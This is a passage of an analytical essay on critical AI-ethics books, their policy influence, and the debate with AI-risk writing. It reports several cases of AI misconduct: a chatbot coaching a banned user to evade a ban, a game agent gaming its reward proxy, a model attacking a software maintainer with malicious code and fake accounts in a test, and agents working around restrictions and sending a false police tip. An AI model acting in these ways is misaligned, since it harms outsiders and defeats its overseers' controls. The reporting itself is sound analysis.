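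The case closely fits Benjamin's definition, because an apparently neutral formula reproduced an inequality without anyone having to intend it. In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin argued that the low spending reflected how little the health system valued Black patients.

It also supports O'Neil's belief that algorithms can be repaired. The researchers worked with the algorithm's maker to predict patients' health as well as their costs, and tested the new version on about 3.7 million patients. With the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With the new one, the excess was 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. Changing the proxy did not address why hospitals spend less on Black patients, but it could get more of the sickest of them into a programme meant for them.

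### D'Ignazio and Klein's seven principles

*Data Feminism* is the most practical of the four books. D'Ignazio and Klein use "feminism" broadly, for work that challenges any unequal distribution of power, including power based on race, class or disability. *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* lists the rules they want data workers to follow.

Black residents of Detroit noticed how many of their children were being killed by commuters' cars on a route through their neighbourhoods. They couldn't find detailed records, so they worked with university geographers to make their own. The resulting 1971 map, "Where Commuters Run Over Black Children on the Pointes-Downtown Track", marks each death with a black dot.

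- **Examine power.** Commuters got a quick drive to work, residents bore the danger, and officials decided which facts to record.
- **Challenge power.** The residents collected what D'Ignazio and Klein call counterdata, figures that people gather themselves when an institution has not.
- **Elevate emotion and embodiment.** The map's title makes readers think of children's bodies, which a neutral heading such as "road deaths" would not.
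- **Rethink binaries and hierarchies.** A category such as "traffic accident" hides the fact that drivers and victims came from different places.
- **Embrace pluralism.** Residents knew where and how children had died, and the geographers knew how to map it.
- **Consider context.** The dots mean little to someone who doesn't know who lived along the road and who drove down it.
- **Make labour visible.** Credit should go to local organisers such as Gwendolyn Warren as well as to the professors.

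The map shows where children died, but not whether Black children ran a greater risk than white children elsewhere in the city. That comparison would require figures on traffic and on the number of children along comparable roads. The residents may not have needed it to demand a safer street. But the seven principles are mostly about how to run a project and whom to involve, so a project could follow all of them and still reach a wrong conclusion.

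D'Ignazio and Klein prefer to speak of oppression rather than bias, because "bias" suggests a fault in a person or a technical system that somebody can correct without changing anything else. They use "oppression" to describe a history of unequal power that produced the fault and will remain after the correction. American Scientist (2021) reports their example of face recognition, which made more mistakes with darker-skinned women because its makers had trained it largely on white men's faces. Adding more varied faces reduces the errors but also gives police a better tool for watching people of colour.

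The hospital algorithm shows both the use and the limits of this contrast. The poor choice of proxy was bias in the technical sense, and a technical change removed most of it. The lower spending on Black patients counts as oppression, which a programmer can't fix. But dismissing the bias as superficial would have left sick people without help while the oppression continued.

In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), Klein and D'Ignazio applied the seven principles to AI research and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. Both respond to how companies build large models, using a great deal of electricity and training on text and pictures mostly without their makers' consent.

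The reviewer in American Scientist judges the book by its own standards. The reviewer objects that only one of its graphics deals explicitly with disability, and that it records a mother's feelings about her daughter's illness, although disability campaigners insist on "nothing about us without us". The reviewer also wanted more on the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves. The book's principles can also conflict. Counting a neglected group may win it resources, but it also creates a list that the authorities can use. D'Ignazio and Klein leave the choice of whether to be counted to the people concerned.

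### Crawford's supply chain

D'Ignazio and Klein added the environment to their principles in 2024, but Crawford's *Atlas of AI* had started with it three years earlier. The book begins with mines, because batteries need lithium and computers need other minerals. It then moves on to workers, including people in an Amazon warehouse, where software sets their pace, and online workers who are paid small amounts to label pictures for use as training data.

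Crawford describes how researchers took police photographs of arrested people, and images from across the web, without asking anyone in them. The categories used to sort photographs of strangers in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, once included insults and moral judgements. Crawford compares this with the skull collection of Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century scientist who used measurements to rank races. The supply chain ends with the state, whose police, armies and intelligence agencies use similar methods to track people. Her evidence for this includes the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency.

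Visits and archives are good for showing that a connection exists and what it is like for the people in it. A reader of the ImageNet labels can see the judgements in them directly. But a visit to a lithium pond can't show how much of the lithium AI uses, since most of it goes into batteries for cars and other products. Beer, in *AI as extraction*, praises the book for making AI seem less otherworldly, but wonders whether anyone can analyse something so vast as a whole. The book's breadth is also a weakness, because almost any harm in mining, warehousing or policing can appear as a harm of AI.

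The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI. The 2024 total covers every kind of data centre, including those that store email and stream films, so AI's share was smaller. These figures support Crawford's claim that AI uses substantial physical resources, but not any suggestion that it was already among the world's largest users of power. Many data centres sharing one local grid can still strain it severely.

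Crawford's best-known sentence is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She calls it not artificial because it is made of minerals, fuel and human work, and nothing that has happened since counts against that. Her denial that AI is intelligent is a claim about its ability, which later developments have made much less convincing.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer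 checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Crawford also wrote that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training or rules laid down in advance. Claude needed an enormous amount of training, but mathematicians need it too, and needing training doesn't make the ability less real. A defender could reply that intelligence requires a body, a social life or purposes of one's own. No theorem could refute Crawford on that definition, but the sentence would then no longer be informative about what AI can do.

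The argument about the physical resources AI consumes applies however capable AI is. If anything, it becomes more pressing as systems improve, because people will find more uses for them and build more data centres to run them.

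## Influence, and the dispute with AI-risk writing

The clearest evidence of the six books' influence on government is that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy cited three of them in the endnotes of its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The *Blueprint* sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or their access to services such as housing and health care. These systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, respect privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and give people a way to reach a human.

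### Traces in policy, auditing and research

The office cited Noble's book for the most specific claim of the three, that searches for "Black girls", "Asian girls" or "Latina girls" return mostly sexualised content "rather than role models, toys, or activities". That was true of Noble's search in 2011, but Urman and Makhortykh's 2020 searches suggest that it was out of date for Black girls by 2022. The office also cited a newer Reuters report about searches such as "Latina teenager", and added that some search engines were working on the problem.

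One endnote cites both O'Neil and Benjamin to support the claim of "extensive evidence" that automated systems amplify inequality. A note on data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, also cites O'Neil. Both notes cite whole books without page numbers, and the links for *Weapons of Math Destruction* lead to its Wikipedia article. The first note begins with a White House report on algorithms and civil rights from May 2016, four months before O'Neil's book came out, so officials were already worried about the subject.

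None of the 115 endnotes cites *Automating Inequality*, *Data Feminism* or *Atlas of AI*. Crawford appears only as a co-author of a 2018 report on impact assessments. The office cited the ACLU on algorithmic surveillance of families, which is Eubanks's subject. It cited the study by Obermeyer and colleagues directly for the hospital score that underrated Black patients' needs, and presented the study as an example of how to find and reduce a bias.

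The Blueprint never had legal force, as the office stated in a disclaimer. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had more weight, and American Banker's *Trump ditched Biden's executive order on AI. What changes?* describes the order as aligned with the Blueprint. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website the same day, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). A new order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The Conference Board, a business research group, thought documents such as the Blueprint were "likely no longer operative". The text remains in the White House's archived pages, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

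The Blueprint's admirers believe it still has influence elsewhere. *On day one* credits it with a "profound influence" on state and local rules. Hendrix and Tucker (2026), in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, introduced Nelson as one of its architects, and Hendrix called it incredibly influential around the world. That may well be right, but a host's introduction is weak evidence. Tracing a clause in a state law back through the Blueprint to one of the books would require the drafters' papers or testimony.

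O'Neil's auditing firm, ORCAA, has had a more practical effect, though this reflects O'Neil's influence more than the book's. When O'Neil announced the firm in *Auditing Algorithms* (2016), it had a webpage and a legal filing but no clients. In November 2023 O'Neil told a US Senate forum, in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), that the firm had worked for regulators and for state and federal enforcement agencies. Colorado's insurance regulator hired it to help carry out a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of consumer data, according to a notice in State of Reform. The White House also consulted the firm about the Blueprint, as it did Google, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce.

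In an early case for the Illinois attorney general, O'Neil analysed a payday lender's data and made the graph that convinced a judge to order restitution. In a July 2026 SuperDataScience interview, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil*, she regrets that the measure behind the graph then disappeared instead of becoming a standard.

Voluntary auditing is weak because it may mostly reach the companies that need it least. O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch, in *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, that her clients "tend to have really good and thoughtful algorithms" and that she had no great hopes for self-regulation. Frazier and O'Neil (2026), in *Let's Do the Science!*, also discuss the risk that an audit creates a false sense of security.

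Some governments have made scrutiny compulsory. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Illinois and Connecticut have passed auditing laws that take effect in 2027. A 2019 Idaho law covers the risk scores courts use before trial. Anyone introducing such a score must first show that it is free of bias, the records used to build it must be open to the public, and the score's makers can't use trade secrecy to withhold evidence from a defendant. The law addresses nearly every point in O'Neil's complaint about opacity, but that doesn't show that legislators had read her book. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and a 2018 statement by civil rights groups had raised similar concerns.

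The books have helped to define a research field. Roytburg and Miller (2025) drew on *Race After Technology*, among other works, for the list of terms used to identify AI ethics papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The books and their authors have also received public recognition. *Weapons of Math Destruction* was a New York Times bestseller and a semifinalist for the National Book Award, according to EDUCAUSE's profile *Cathy O'Neil*. Noble won a MacArthur fellowship in 2021 and Benjamin in 2024, although the fellowships reward a body of work more than a single book.

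Ben Green's *Algorithmic Realism* (MIT Press, October 2026) is a successor with a more practical aim. In Hendrix's interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), Green describes helping to build a model for Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. The city had no money to act on the predictions and too few technical staff to keep the software running. Green therefore wants data scientists to judge an algorithm by what happens once people use it, and to give less weight to its accuracy and fairness scores. The Allegheny studies support that advice, because workers there often overrode the algorithm's score.

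### The authors on AI risk

Three of the authors also wrote against the fear of superintelligent machines. In June 2016, two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. Crawford called this fear "a distraction from the very real problems" that AI was already causing at work and in the courts. Crawford wrote that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might well be the biggest threat, while people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats to fear.

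At the end of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford called the hope that AI will solve everything and the fear that it will destroy everything "metaphysical twins". She argued that both attribute power to the technology and ignore the history and institutions behind it.

O'Neil made a similar argument in *Know Thy Futurist*, a 2017 essay for *Boston Review*. She sorts people who predict the future of technology by whether they expect a "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, and by whether the future excites or worries them. She sympathizes with those who doubt the singularity but worry about what technology is doing now. A reviewer of her book in the magazine *Comment* had already drawn that lesson, calling the robot apocalypse of the *Terminator* films a distraction from "data machines that don't need sentience to do harm".

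In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, a 2024 essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Benjamin criticizes longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. She connects it to the history of eugenics and argues that its supporters in the technology industry present their self-interest as concern for humanity.

These essays are mostly about who is worried and why. That can explain why a fear gets money and airtime, but the wealth of the men who hold it has no bearing on how likely the danger is. Crawford's remark about twins is more fundamental. Companies decide what to build and how fast, so even a catastrophe caused by AI would result partly from human decisions. Yet AI-risk writers are worried about a machine its makers can no longer correct, and in that case some of the power would lie in the technology.

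### The distraction argument

The essays share a claim that became much more common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It has three steps:

1. Attention, money and expertise are limited.
2. Speculation about future catastrophe uses up some of the supply that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. AI companies gain, because the speculation makes their products look powerful and turns regulators towards the future.

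Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, gives a current version of this argument in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (September 2026), writing that fantasies of rebellious machines distract "growing regulatory conversations from the tangible harms" of AI companies' products. Marx's main example is a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account over violent scenarios but had not told the police. The killer opened a second account, and the chatbot advised presenting such scenarios as fiction to avoid another ban. Roytburg and Miller call the effect of this distraction "deferred justice", since people whom AI harms today must wait until the speculative risks are dealt with.

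Attention is limited, but it is harder to show that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to AI's other dangers. Time spent on catastrophe might instead come out of time spent on football or taxes, and alarm about one danger from AI may make people more curious about the others. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the argument premise by premise and questioned its causal claims. Some critics hold that talk of extinction drove the hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew the investment, which then raised fears about where AI was heading.

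Events in September 2026 are mixed evidence on whether companies gain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Pausing training is expensive, which counts against seeing it as advertising. But the measures were voluntary, and attempts to pass binding ones stalled in Congress, which is the outcome Marx would expect the companies to want. However, two of the bills that senators blocked were about AI safety, so it is hard to argue that lawmakers had given fears of catastrophe the priority that present harms deserved.

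The argument also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Marx believes these scenarios will never happen, in which case all attention to them is wasted. If there is a real chance of one, society must compare two dangers and divide its effort between them. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle justifies looking into the risk but doesn't determine how much money to spend on it.

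### Where the two concerns meet

Others reply that the two concerns support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways in which existing systems, well short of human-level intelligence, could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. On that view, work on present systems also addresses catastrophic risk. Marx's own example, a chatbot teaching a user how to get round a safeguard, also supports this view. It is a present harm, and preventing it is a standard topic in AI safety, the research field that grew up around AI-risk writing.

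Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) makes a technical connection between AI ethics and AI-risk writing. Christian discusses COMPAS, which used arrests as a proxy for crime, alongside a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game, with points as a proxy for winning. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there hitting them, outscoring human players without finishing the race. The hospital algorithm failed in a similar way when it used cost as a proxy for need. All three systems did better on the proxy than on the goal their makers had in mind.

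The parallel is limited because the hospital's software did nothing to stop people from correcting it, whereas AI-risk writers fear a system capable enough to hide the problem or resist correction.

From 2026, discussions of loss of control could draw on a real incident as well as thought experiments. That July, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had live internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were switched off. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often, although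 when asked separately it frequently said that an attack would be harmful.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

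These incidents were minor and far from catastrophic, but AI agents did act against outsiders in ways their operators had not intended, so it is no longer accurate to treat the whole subject as science fiction. The incidents also raise the usual questions of critical AI ethics, because an institute and a company chose the test conditions and the software maintainer and the police had no say.

### Evidence on attention and collaboration

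Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about future AI catastrophes makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes, mainly on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how large their impact would be.

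The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophes.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45). Those two figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

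Reading five headlines is a much weaker experience than living through years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without giving anything up, whereas a parliament that spends a day on one bill can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

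The evidence on institutions is patchier. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one dealt with effects on society, such as threats to democracy and civil rights. That looks like crowding out, although the organisers said other international bodies were already handling present harms. In the same week, Biden issued an executive order covering both safety tests and discrimination, and ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong and that the two camps had often benefited from each other's advocacy in Washington, despite their reluctance to work together.

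Roytburg and Miller measured that reluctance among researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords related to AI safety or AI ethics, then used a language model to discard false matches, which left 6,442 papers. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same camp. Yet 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were "mixed", meaning that their work contained both safety and ethics keywords.

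Both figures can be right because one counts authors and the other counts links. A single keyword from the other list made an author mixed, so a person with nineteen safety terms and one ethics term counted the same as someone who divided their time equally. A researcher can write an occasional paper on fairness and still work almost entirely with safety colleagues. The figures for links fit a count with only two camps. Same-camp links made up 73.5 per cent of those involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics researcher. That means there were about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the camps, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83 per cent, were within a camp. This calculation leaves no links for a third group, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors to the camp they leaned towards.

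Just 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed, and some of the overlap may be only verbal. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so one paper could match both without connecting the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller's own figures suggest that the divide is milder than the "schism" they call it. They counted the pairs of authors connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links. Such chains connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. They connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.
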